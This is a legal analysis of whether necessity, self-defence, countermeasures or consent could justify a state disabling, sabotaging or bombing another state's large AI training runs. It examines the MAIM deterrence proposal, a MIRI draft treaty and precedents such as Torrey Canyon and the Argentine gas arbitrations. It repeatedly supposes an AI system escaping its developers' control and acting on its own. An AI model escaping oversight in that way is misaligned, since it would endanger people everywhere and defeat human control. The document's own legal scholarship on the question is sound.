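# Necessity and anticipatory self-defence as justifications for stopping dangerous AI training in another state

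## What would a state have to justify if it stopped another state's AI training?

Necessity and anticipatory self-defence are two arguments a state can use in international law to justify an act against another state that would otherwise be unlawful. A state that pleads necessity admits that it broke an obligation but argues that this was the only way to protect something essential from a grave and imminent danger. A state that pleads anticipatory self-defence argues that it used force to stop an armed attack that was about to begin. Both arguments are old. Governments have pleaded necessity, or something close to it, to justify not paying debts and abandoning work on a dam on the Danube, and lawyers still trace anticipatory self-defence to a dispute over a steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837.

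Some writers and analysts propose that a state might disable, sabotage or even bomb the computers on which another country's companies train artificial intelligence. A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters, usually on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Those who worry most about such runs fear that one will produce a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that the resulting catastrophe would reach every country. No court has ruled on a case of this kind, so any answer has to come from general rules that states made for other problems, such as military attacks and disputes over rivers.

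### The case of State A and State B

Suppose a private company in State B has begun a very large training run, and B's government permits it. State A thinks the run could end in disaster and wants it stopped. The two states are at peace, no treaty between them limits AI training, and the United Nations Security Council has taken no decision on the matter.

A has three measures available. It could remotely disable the company's chips to halt the computation. It could corrupt the run through a cyber operation, leaving the company with a useless model. Or it could bomb the data centre. This order, from mildest to gravest, is only rough. A shutdown that A can lift the next day is much less serious than one that wrecks the hardware, and a data centre may also serve customers, some in other countries, who have nothing to do with AI.

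What A knows also matters. At the first of three stages, A has only expert forecasts. At the second, tests show that a model close to completion has dangerous abilities. At the third, a system is already acting outside its developer's control. A's evidence improves from one stage to the next, but its chances of averting the danger may not, because by the third stage the system it feared already exists and halting the training run may no longer contain it.

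### The rules in A's way

The basic prohibition is in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. That last clause makes it hard for A to argue that a single air raid falls outside the ban because it takes no territory and topples no government. Bombing the data centre is a use of force on any ordinary reading. The other two measures are harder to classify, because states have not agreed how much damage a cyber operation must do before it counts as force. An operation that made equipment burn would be close to a bomb in its effects, but one that only spoiled a calculation would be much less so.

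One of the Charter's two exceptions to the ban is authorisation by the Security Council. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures without armed force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations or communications, or military action under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so nothing in its text stops the Council from deciding that a privately run computation is one. A would not need to show that anyone had attacked it.

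The obstacle is the Council's voting rule, which requires nine of fifteen votes for such a decision, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. If B is a permanent member, it can therefore veto measures against itself.

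Self-defence is the other exception. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace and security. A state relying on this right must report to the Council immediately. An armed attack is graver than a use of force, so a state can suffer unlawful force without gaining a right to use force in response. Whether a state must wait until it is attacked has long been disputed. Much of the dispute concerns a formula that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in 1841, after the steamboat affair, which requires the need to act to be instant and overwhelming.

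A can break international law even if its action falls below the threshold of force. States must respect each other's sovereignty, which includes each state's authority over what happens on its own territory, and must not intervene in each other's affairs. The duty not to intervene rests on customary law, the body of rules that grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Article 2(7) of the Charter protects matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but only from intervention by the United Nations itself.

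The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the standard text on how states answer for their breaches, equate intervention with "coercive interference" in another state's affairs. State A could argue that disabling a private company's chips does not coerce State B, because A has demanded nothing of B's government. B could answer that A has taken away its right to decide whether to permit AI training on its soil. B's argument seems stronger. Still, it is unsettled how much remote interference breaches sovereignty and how much pressure counts as coercion, and A might win on one of these points if the interruption was brief and harmless. A should expect to need a defence for the corrupted run, and certainly for the bomb.

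### How a state comes to answer for an act

Lawyers call the ban on force and the duty of non-intervention primary rules, because they set out what a state must do. Secondary rules determine what follows when a state breaks one. The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, spent nearly half a century on its articles, which are mostly secondary rules. The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly commended them to governments and left open whether to turn them into one. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, complains that tribunals nonetheless tend to apply them as though states had widely ratified them, and that the authority for the article on necessity is circular. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, treated the plea as customary law, citing only the Commission's draft, and the Commission then cited the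 Court. The criticism is fair, but it would probably not help either side much, because a tribunal that heard B's complaint would very likely go through the articles one by one.

Under Articles 1 and 2, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. A will rarely be able to deny that the conduct is attributable to it. The acts of its air force and intelligence services are its own acts. If A told a private chip manufacturer to switch off the chips and the manufacturer complied, the shutdown would also be attributable to A under Article 8, which covers conduct on a state's instructions. It would make no difference if A's parliament had authorised the operation by statute, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of international law.

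The conduct of private persons is not, as such, attributed to the state they live in, so the training run is the company's act and not B's. B can still be responsible for its own failures. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ held Albania responsible for damage to British ships from mines that another state had apparently laid, because Albania knew or should have known about the mines and gave no warning. A could similarly argue that B must not knowingly let a company on its territory endanger other countries. But A would have to establish both the duty and the breach, which would be difficult with only forecasts as evidence. On the facts supposed here, B may have done nothing unlawful.

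A therefore needs what the articles call a circumstance precluding wrongfulness, a ground on which the law does not treat a breach as wrongful. Articles 20 to 25 list six: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. The International Law Commission says they operate "as a shield rather than a sword". They protect a state against an otherwise sound claim but do not end the obligation, so the state must comply again once the emergency has passed. Under Article 27, a successful plea also leaves open the question of compensation. When Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning its part in the Danube dam project, it acknowledged that it would have to compensate its partner in any event. A might likewise have to pay for the ruined training run even if its plea succeeded.

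It is also unclear whether a successful plea would make A's action lawful or only excuse it. Vidmar points out that the articles draw no systematic line between justifications and excuses, and illustrates the difference with an example from the international lawyer Vaughan Lowe. A legal system that wants to spare drivers who speed to hospital in an emergency can authorise them to speed, or it can leave speeding unlawful and not prosecute them. The ICJ's language in the Danube case suggests that necessity follows the second model. Even a valid plea would not have meant that Hungary had acted in accordance with the treaty, only that it bore no responsibility. If the law authorised A to enter B's networks, B would arguably have no right to keep it out. If the law only excused A afterwards, B could go on defending its data centre, and both states might stay within the law.

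Once B has shown a breach attributable to A, A bears the burden of proving the facts that justify or excuse it. The International Law Commission remarks that often only the state making the plea fully knows those facts. But the company in B holds the AI model's test results and training records, so A may have to prove a danger without access to them.

### Which grounds could A use?

Two of the six justifications, force majeure and distress, are easy to rule out. Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes a state materially unable to comply, as when a storm drives its aircraft into foreign airspace. But A would be acting by choice. Distress applies when an official has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care, as when a captain shelters a ship in a foreign port. General emergencies fall under necessity instead.

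Consent would be the simplest ground. If B agreed to a shutdown, A would not wrong B by acting within the limits of that agreement. B could consent in advance, for instance in a treaty on AI. But B must express its consent freely, and A cannot presume it by arguing that B would have agreed if it had understood the danger. Article 20 concerns the consent of states, so A cannot rely on the company's consent either, even if the company bought its chips on terms that allow the seller to switch them off remotely. Those terms may matter in a contract dispute.

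Countermeasures are the ordinary way for an injured state to press a wrongdoer to comply with its obligations. They allow the injured state to suspend some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer. The wrong must actually have occurred, and a state that misjudges this acts at its own risk. The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, free of force, and reversible as far as possible. Remotely disabling the chips could perhaps meet these conditions if A restored them once B had complied. Deliberately ruining the model looks much less like temporary pressure. In either case, A would have to show that B had broken an obligation owed to it, and it may be unable to.

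Another limit is that a countermeasure excuses A only towards the state that did the wrong. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert group's restatement of the international law on cyber operations, has a separate rule on necessity. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay on that rule, explains that necessity might be needed when an operation against one country spills into others, which often happens because digital infrastructure is so interconnected. If A's cyber operation against the company also disrupted services in a neutral State C, A could not justify that disruption as a countermeasure, because C had done nothing wrong. A would have to plead necessity, which does not require the affected state to be at fault.

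*Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness*, a study of Article 21, explains that self-defence has two separate legal effects. First, it is an exception to the Charter's ban on force, so a state that lawfully defends itself does not breach Article 2(4). Second, under Article 21, it precludes the wrongfulness of other breaches committed by the same act. Bombing a data centre in B, for example, also violates B's sovereignty and may breach treaties between the two states. A state acting in self-defence must still obey the humanitarian law that protects civilians in war and respect the human rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency.

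The table compares the four grounds that remain.

| Ground | What triggers it | Must the target state have done wrong? | Does it allow force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent (Article 20) | The target state's valid agreement to the act | No | Yes, within the limits of the agreement |
| Self-defence (Article 21) | An armed attack; states and scholars dispute whether an imminent one is enough | Normally yes: the attack is the wrong | Yes, if necessary and proportionate |
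| Countermeasures (Article 22) | An earlier breach of an obligation owed to the state that responds | Yes | No |
| Necessity (Article 25) | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No | Disputed |

The word "necessary" in the second row refers to a condition of the right of self-defence, that force must be necessary to repel the attack. The plea of necessity in the fourth row is a separate ground with its own conditions, and it can apply where there has been no attack.

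### Rules that no excuse can reach

The entry "disputed" in the last row comes mainly from Article 26, under which none of the listed circumstances can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*). A peremptory norm is a rule that the international community of states as a whole accepts as one from which no state may depart, even by treaty. For example, the commentary on the articles states that "a genocide cannot justify a counter-genocide". It names only a few such norms: the bans on genocide, aggression, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, and the right to self-determination.

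For State A, the important word in that list is "aggression". If the whole of Article 2(4) is peremptory, necessity can never excuse a bombing, however grave the danger. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* takes this view and concludes that necessity gives a state no separate legal basis for military action. If only aggression is peremptory, necessity might still excuse some lesser uses of force. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* leaves the point undecided. Self-defence avoids this difficulty because lawful self-defence does not breach the ban on force, so there is no breach of that ban to excuse.

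A's choice of measure affects which arguments it can use. To justify a bombing, A needs Security Council authorisation, B's consent or a claim of self-defence, unless it can persuade a court that necessity covers some uses of force. For remote disabling, A can argue necessity more freely, and it can also argue countermeasures if B has breached an obligation owed to A. Corrupting the training run could count as a use of force or fall short of one, depending on how much damage it does and where a tribunal sets the threshold.

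### Two different dangers

A's legal position also depends on what it fears. It might fear that the AI system will cause a catastrophe against the wishes of both B and the company that built it (the loss-of-control danger), or that B will deliberately use advanced AI to attack or subjugate other countries (the domination danger). People often conflate the two in public argument, but the law treats them quite differently.

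A loss of control over AI would be more like a dam failure or a tanker leak than an invasion, because nobody would intend the harm and B's own population would be among the victims. Necessity fits this situation at least in outline, because it depends on the peril and the means of averting it, and the peril can come from a natural disaster as well as from a hostile government. Self-defence fits poorly because B is not attacking anyone, and it is far from clear that an AI system that has escaped its developers' control can commit an armed attack in the legal sense. Some authorities support self-defence against non-state attackers, but they concern armed groups.

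The danger of domination fits self-defence better than necessity, because a hostile state preparing to overpower its neighbours is the sort of threat for which the law of self-defence exists. A's difficulty is timing, since a training run is at most a preparation, perhaps an early one, and B may never use the result as A fears. Necessity does not look like an easy way around that problem. The commentary on Article 25 says that the plea does not cover conduct which the primary rules already regulate, and it mentions the use of force in particular.

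The two dangers also require different evidence. Tests on a nearly finished model can show what it is able to do, which bears directly on whether its makers could lose control of it, but they reveal very little about what B's government intends to do with it. To show that, A would need evidence of B's plans, even if it had conclusive proof at the second stage that the model was dangerous. At the third stage, a system is already acting outside its developer's control, so the danger is by definition loss of control. A may therefore have its best evidence in the situation where self-defence, the clearer legal route to using force, fits worst.

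## Who has proposed stopping AI training by force or sabotage, and on what legal ground?

Most people who have proposed stopping AI training in another country are AI researchers or strategists, and they have written far more about why a state should do it than about whether it would be legal. Some want governments to agree on a ban and enforce it with airstrikes as a last resort. Others expect rival powers to sabotage each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. The most explicit legal claim is in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, which relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter. Lawyers have begun to join the discussion. In September, Koh and Walton (2026) responded to warnings from the heads of AI companies in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. In October, Future of Citizenship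 asked what international law says about using force to stop rogue AI in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*.

### A ban backed by airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, brought the idea to a wide audience in a 2023 article in TIME. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and wanted governments to track every sale of the chips used for them. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement to halt built a large cluster of chips, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, but he did not discuss the UN Charter.

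Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that attacks by individuals cannot prevent a catastrophe, because other researchers and companies would carry on. He says a ban would have to apply everywhere, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built in California, and that only states acting together could enforce it. He calls their force "lawful" because it would come from a few known sources and follow rules that anyone could learn and obey. He compares it to tax collection, where people who pay need not fear the police.

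Yudkowsky's main example is a hypothetical in which North Korea steals chips and builds a data centre that nobody can monitor. He would have diplomats say plainly that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He would accept some risk of nuclear retaliation, though he thinks it unlikely. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when one government misread another's intentions, citing Germany's invasion of Poland and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

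Clear warnings may well prevent wars, but they do not make force lawful under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The warning may be a separate violation, because Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force. The International Court of Justice reasoned in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be. By that reasoning, the ultimatum to North Korea is lawful only if the threatened airstrike would be.

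The comparison with taxes has a similar weakness. A taxpayer is under the authority of the state that collects the tax, but North Korea would not have joined the ban and owes no obedience to the United States or China. The Security Council comes closest to having such authority over states. If the great powers were as frightened as Yudkowsky thinks they should be, they could ask the Council to authorise the strike. Authorisation would give his proposal the legal basis it lacks. The United States and China each hold a veto, so if both supported the strike, the remaining condition would be that none of the other three permanent members vetoed it.

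### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It argues that no great power would tolerate a rival coming close to building a superintelligence, because the rival might use the system to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it and harm everyone. Threatened states would therefore sabotage the project, and each government, knowing this, would hesitate to race ahead. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It describes escalating measures, from spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres, and recommends building data centres far from cities so that fewer people would be in danger.

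Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to see how close a rival is to superintelligence. A state could notice too late to act, or panic and attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to this and other criticisms that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that the temptation to sabotage exists whether or not anyone names it, and that agreed warnings and limits could make it less dangerous.

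*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The prediction may be correct, but it gives states no legal ground for doing so. Neither does the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government that threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack can at least say that it would be responding to an armed attack, as Article 51 of the UN Charter requires. MAIM depends on the threat to act earlier, while the rival is still training a model. Covert sabotage would also do little to change the law over time. A state that denies the sabotage has expressed no belief that the law allowed it, so its conduct does not help to form a customary rule.

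Planning for this kind of intervention has nevertheless entered the policy debate in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States conduct an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks, a lower threshold than superintelligence. This recommendation is for an exercise, not a strike. The same list of recommendations includes diplomatic channels with China on AI and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. It gives no legal ground for an intervention.

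Some of the CNAS study's findings would make a claim of self-defence harder to argue. CNAS concludes that a state which built AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power and might fail. The study also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's, at least for now. A US president who ordered a strike would have to explain why a Chinese success meant an attack on the United States and not just a stronger competitor. CNAS also warns that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight, which could make it unclear when to order the strike. The president would also have to explain why talks could not have worked. In May 2026 the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for more discussions.

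### What the MIRI draft would allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10²². They would also restrict research into better algorithms and put every sizeable cluster of AI chips under inspection. The upper limit is low by current standards. By the drafters' figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation.

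Article XII covers "Protective Actions". Its first paragraph states that the development of superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, cites the right of self-defence in Article 51, and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". Under the second paragraph, a party may act when it has credible evidence that any state or other actor is working to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to do so. The permitted measures include all those open to State A. A party could sabotage the work by cyber operation, disable the facility, seize the chips or destroy them by military action.

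Under the draft, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. It must publish a statement that identifies the target and commits the party to stop once specified conditions are met. The coalition's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, reviews the operation afterwards.

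These limits are sensible, and some resemble existing law. But the draft differs from the Charter on several points that would matter to State A.

| | Article XII of the MIRI draft | Article 51 of the UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| What allows a state to act? | Credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence, or of an imminent intention to begin them | An armed attack; states and scholars dispute whether an imminent one is enough |
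| Whom must it inform? | The public, at the start or as soon as security permits | The Security Council, immediately |
| When must it stop? | When the coalition certifies that the activities have ceased, the hardware is surrendered or destroyed, or the acting state decides that the threat has passed | At the latest, when the Security Council has taken the measures necessary for peace and security |
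| Who reviews the action? | The coalition's Executive Council | The Security Council, and a court if it has jurisdiction |

The largest gap is in the first row. The argument over imminence in the law of self-defence concerns an attack, whereas Article XII requires the forbidden AI work to be imminent, and that work may be a long way from any attack. The drafters close this gap by declaring in advance that superintelligence threatens everyone. State A would then need evidence of what the company in State B was doing and why, but it would not have to prove that the work was dangerous. Forecasts, which are all A has at the first stage, might be enough. Yet a threat to everyone is closer to the "threat to the peace" on which the Security Council can act than to the armed attack that Article 51 requires.

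Self-defence is also an odd choice for the danger Scher and colleagues fear most, which is that a superintelligence would escape human control, whatever its makers intended. The plea of necessity would fit that danger better, but Article XII does not mention it.

Article XII also protects civilians less strictly than humanitarian law does. It requires parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Under humanitarian law, an attacker may not go ahead if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, even if the mission cannot succeed otherwise.

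### Whom could the clause bind?

If State B has joined the agreement, A's best argument is consent rather than self-defence. By ratifying the treaty, B arguably agreed that other parties could act against it on the stated conditions. States sometimes accept forcible intervention in advance. For example, the African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's members decide together through its Assembly, whereas Article XII lets a single party act on its own assessment of the evidence. B would also certainly try to withdraw its consent just before an intervention, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can do so.

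The position is weaker if B has left the agreement. Article XV of the draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time. Under the same article, a state that has left "remains subject to Protective Actions". The duties during the notice period could be enforceable. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it unless the treaty provides otherwise, so B could have accepted some duties that outlast its membership. But it is much harder to argue that B agreed to be bombed at any time in the future, even long after it had left.

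The drafters cite as precedent the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon. The Council could impose them because its powers come from the UN Charter and do not depend on which other treaties a state has joined. The remaining parties to the non-proliferation treaty gained no right to attack North Korea on their own.

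If B never joined, Article XII cannot bind it, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. B would have no duty to respect the limits on training, so it is hard to see how it could act "in violation of" them, as the clause requires. It would keep all its existing rights, including the right to claim compensation and, if the bombing was an unlawful armed attack, to defend itself by force. The parties promise in Article XII not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or as a justification for force. That promise might calm relations among the parties, but it would not restrain B, the state most likely to retaliate.

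It could, however, leave B without help. Article 51 allows other countries to help defend the victim of an armed attack, but an ally of B that had signed the agreement would have promised not to use force on that basis, even though B never accepted the agreement itself.

### Can a treaty permit more than the Charter?

Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a member's Charter obligations priority over its obligations under any other agreement. That rule may not be needed here, because Article XII permits parties to act but does not oblige them to. A could comply with both texts by leaving the data centre alone. The permission does not affect the duty that A owes B under Article 2(4) of the Charter.

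The parties also cannot escape that duty by agreeing on a definition. The General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) lists bombardment of another state's territory as an example of aggression and adds that no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression. The Security Council can consider other circumstances when it decides whether aggression has occurred, but the coalition cannot make that decision for the rest of the world.

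The ban on aggression is also peremptory, which creates a more serious risk. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded, and Article 44 does not allow the parties to remove the offending clause and keep the rest. If a court found that Article XII authorised aggression, the whole agreement could be void, including the training limits and inspections that make up most of it.

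A court would probably try hard to avoid that result. It could rely on the reference to Article 51 to read Article XII as permitting only what the law of self-defence already permits. The treaty would then survive, but Article XII would add little, because it would give A no new right to use force against a non-party. A broader reading would endanger the treaty.

The clause proposed by Scher and colleagues would have its strongest legal basis if nearly every country joined, as they hope. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, later agreement and practice among the parties to a treaty count when interpreting it. If almost all UN members formally declared that self-defence covers pre-emptive action against superintelligence, that would be serious evidence of what Article 51 now means. A handful of signatories could not make this argument. Even with near-universal membership, the clause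 would matter most against the few countries that had refused to join, and those countries could reply that they never agreed to the new interpretation.

The drafters also rely on past practice, but much of it concerns the Security Council. They cite its sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and the inspections it set up in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after disputes over those inspections, they relied on earlier Council resolutions, but Russia and China rejected that interpretation. Another example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, but neither has offered a legal justification. The closest parallel is the Israeli and US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and its value as a precedent depends largely on how other states reacted.

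Scher and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated, and believe states will protect themselves whatever a treaty says. They prefer to state the possibility openly because the threat deters violations and a written clause can limit force that governments might use anyway. This is a good reason to write rules for such operations, but it does not show that the operations would be lawful.

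The treaty's limits on force could remain binding even if its permission to use force is invalid. States may accept tighter restrictions than the Charter imposes, so the parties could validly promise to publish their reasons, seize no territory and submit to review. The drafters could keep those promises and replace the words authorising force with a statement that the treaty leaves rights under the Charter unchanged. The threat might then sound weaker, but A would lose no right that it could have used against a non-party, and the rest of the treaty would be safer.

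## What must a state show to plead necessity?

A state that pleads necessity under Article 25 must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". It must also show that the act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea is unavailable if the obligation itself excludes it, or if the state contributed to the emergency.

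The International Law Commission worded these conditions in the negative, so a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets them. The Commission chose this wording to stress that the plea is exceptional and because it worried about abuse. Its example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in August 1914, when the German chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law.

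The conditions are cumulative, as the ICJ confirmed in 1997, so the plea fails if a state misses any one of them. The state is also not the sole judge of whether it has met them. Each condition guards against a different abuse. The "only way" condition prevents a government in real danger from burdening a neighbour with a problem that the government could have solved at home at greater cost. Under the rule on contribution, a state cannot cause a crisis and then use it as an excuse.

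Pleas of necessity rarely succeed. Sloane found that before the investment disputes over Argentina's economic crisis, tribunals had upheld them only where a state was trying to preserve itself.

### What counts as an essential interest?

The Commission did not define "essential interest" because it thought the meaning would depend on the circumstances. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who proposed the original article in 1980, gave examples, including a state's political or economic survival, its essential services, internal peace, the survival of part of its population, and its natural environment. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, defends the plea and thinks tribunals can be generous about what counts as an essential interest, since the other conditions are easier for them to review.

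An early environmental example is the dispute over Russian fur seals. In 1893 Russia banned sealing in an area of the high seas where unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate a seal population. No state had jurisdiction there, and ships of all countries were normally free to use the area. The Russian foreign minister wrote to the British ambassador of the "absolute necessity of immediate provisional measures" because the hunting season was about to begin, and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement.

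The episode fits Article 25 well because the deadline was real and Russia described its measure as provisional, but it is less convincing as a precedent. Manton acknowledges that Russia may simply have been protecting its own sealing business. Sloane doubts that states in environmental episodes like this one are making a legal claim at all, since an official can call something necessary without invoking a legal rule.

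A government's survival in office is not an essential interest. In *Von Pezold v Zimbabwe* (2015), landowners sued after settlers and war veterans occupied their farms and the government failed to remove the occupiers. The tribunal found that the only interest at stake was the political survival of the government and its president. Zimbabwe had declared no state of emergency, voters had rejected the land reforms in a referendum, and the police could have controlled the situation.

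A state may also rely on an essential interest of the international community as a whole. James Crawford, who oversaw the final version of the articles, later acknowledged that this part was a "progressive development", meaning it went beyond what states already accepted as law. Manton found little state practice to support it. State A would therefore have a stronger plea if it relied on the danger to its own people as well as to humanity.

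### How serious must the danger be?

An essential interest can be under strain without being in grave peril. In the *Russian Indemnity* arbitration of 1912, the Ottoman Empire blamed its financial troubles for its delay in paying a debt to Russia. It called this defence force majeure, but the International Law Commission considers it closer to necessity. The tribunal accepted that international duties may weaken when a state's very existence is in danger. But paying the Russian claimants would not have ruined the empire. It owed them only about six million francs, and during the same period it had borrowed at favourable rates and paid off much of a public debt estimated at 350 million francs.

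The state must also establish objectively that the peril exists, and fear of a possible danger is not enough. "Imminent" normally means close in time, but the ICJ said in the Danube dam case that a distant peril might also count if it is certain to arrive.

### Was there another way?

The plea fails if the state had another lawful way to protect itself, even one that was more expensive or less convenient. According to the Commission, the alternatives include working with other states or through international organisations.

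Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon* disaster is the best-known case of a government trying other methods first. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. The government stressed the extreme danger and said it had exhausted all other means. No state protested, and governments later agreed a convention on when a coastal state may intervene at sea to prevent oil pollution.

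Britain's bombing of the wreck is an attractive precedent for State A because Britain destroyed foreign private property to prevent a disaster. But Britain offered no legal justification, so the episode shows only that other states tolerated the bombing, not that they accepted a plea of necessity. The wreck was also on the high seas, so Britain did not have to enter another country's territory to reach it.

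The ICJ rejected necessity on the "only way" condition in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. In paragraph 140, the Court said it was not convinced that building the wall along the chosen route was the only means of protecting Israel against the peril it had invoked. The Court objected to this measure in this place, so it did not need to deny that Israel faced a danger. Its reasoning is very brief and does not explain which alternatives would have been enough.

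### Whose interests weigh more?

Article 25 also protects the state harmed by the act. Read literally, it rules out the plea whenever the act seriously impairs one of that state's essential interests, even if the act averts a much greater harm. Manton argues that the condition instead requires weighing that interest against the one the act protects. Ago's original proposal did this, and the committee that reworded it said it had not changed the meaning. The Commission's commentary likewise requires the protected interest to outweigh all others on "a reasonable assessment of the competing interests".

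Ago thought this comparison would rarely be difficult. Britain's interest in a clean coast plainly mattered more than Liberia's interest in a wreck. In the *Orinoco* case of 1905, Venezuela infringed a French company's concession on land that Colombia also claimed, and the risk of war with Colombia outweighed the company's business interests.

Sloane is less confident, because international law has no agreed ranking of interests, whereas a national court can usually infer one from its country's laws and society. Manton replies that self-defence and countermeasures also require difficult judgements about proportionality, and hardly anyone wants to abolish them for that reason. For close cases, he would require the protected interest to clearly outweigh the other. That rule is sensible, but in the examples he and Ago rely on, one interest far outweighs the other, so they offer little guidance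 for a dispute in which both states have something vital to lose.

Some obligations exclude the plea, either expressly or because of their purpose. Much of international humanitarian law does so because states wrote it for emergencies. Several human rights treaties have their own emergency clauses, which let a government suspend certain rights under strict conditions. Manton argues that a government which fails to meet those conditions cannot invoke necessity under Article 25 instead. The ICJ raised the question in the *Wall* opinion but did not decide it.

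### One crisis, two answers

In the 1990s Argentina privatised its gas industry and promised investors that it would calculate gas tariffs in US dollars. Its economy collapsed at the end of 2001. In January 2002 an emergency law ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and converted the tariffs into pesos, which soon lost most of their value.

CMS and LG&E, two American companies with shares in Argentine gas businesses, each brought an arbitration claim against Argentina under its investment treaty with the United States. The two tribunals reached opposite conclusions on necessity, even though the treaty was the same and one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both.

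| | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| How severe was the crisis? | Severe, but not a total collapse | Severe enough to threaten essential interests |
| Was Argentina's response the only way? | No, because economists could point to other policies | Yes, because Argentina had to adopt some economic recovery package |
| Did Argentina contribute to the crisis? | Yes, its policies contributed significantly | The investors had not proved that it did |
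| Result | Argentina had to pay about $133 million | Argentina was not liable for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003 |

The tribunals asked different questions about the "only way" requirement. The CMS tribunal asked whether Argentina could have adopted any other policy. The experts before it disagreed about alternatives such as adopting the dollar or subsidising the people worst affected. The tribunal said it was not its task to decide which policy would have been better, but concluded that Argentina's measures were not the only ones available. The LG&E tribunal asked whether Argentina had needed a broad economic plan. Once it decided that Argentina had, the details of the plan made little difference.

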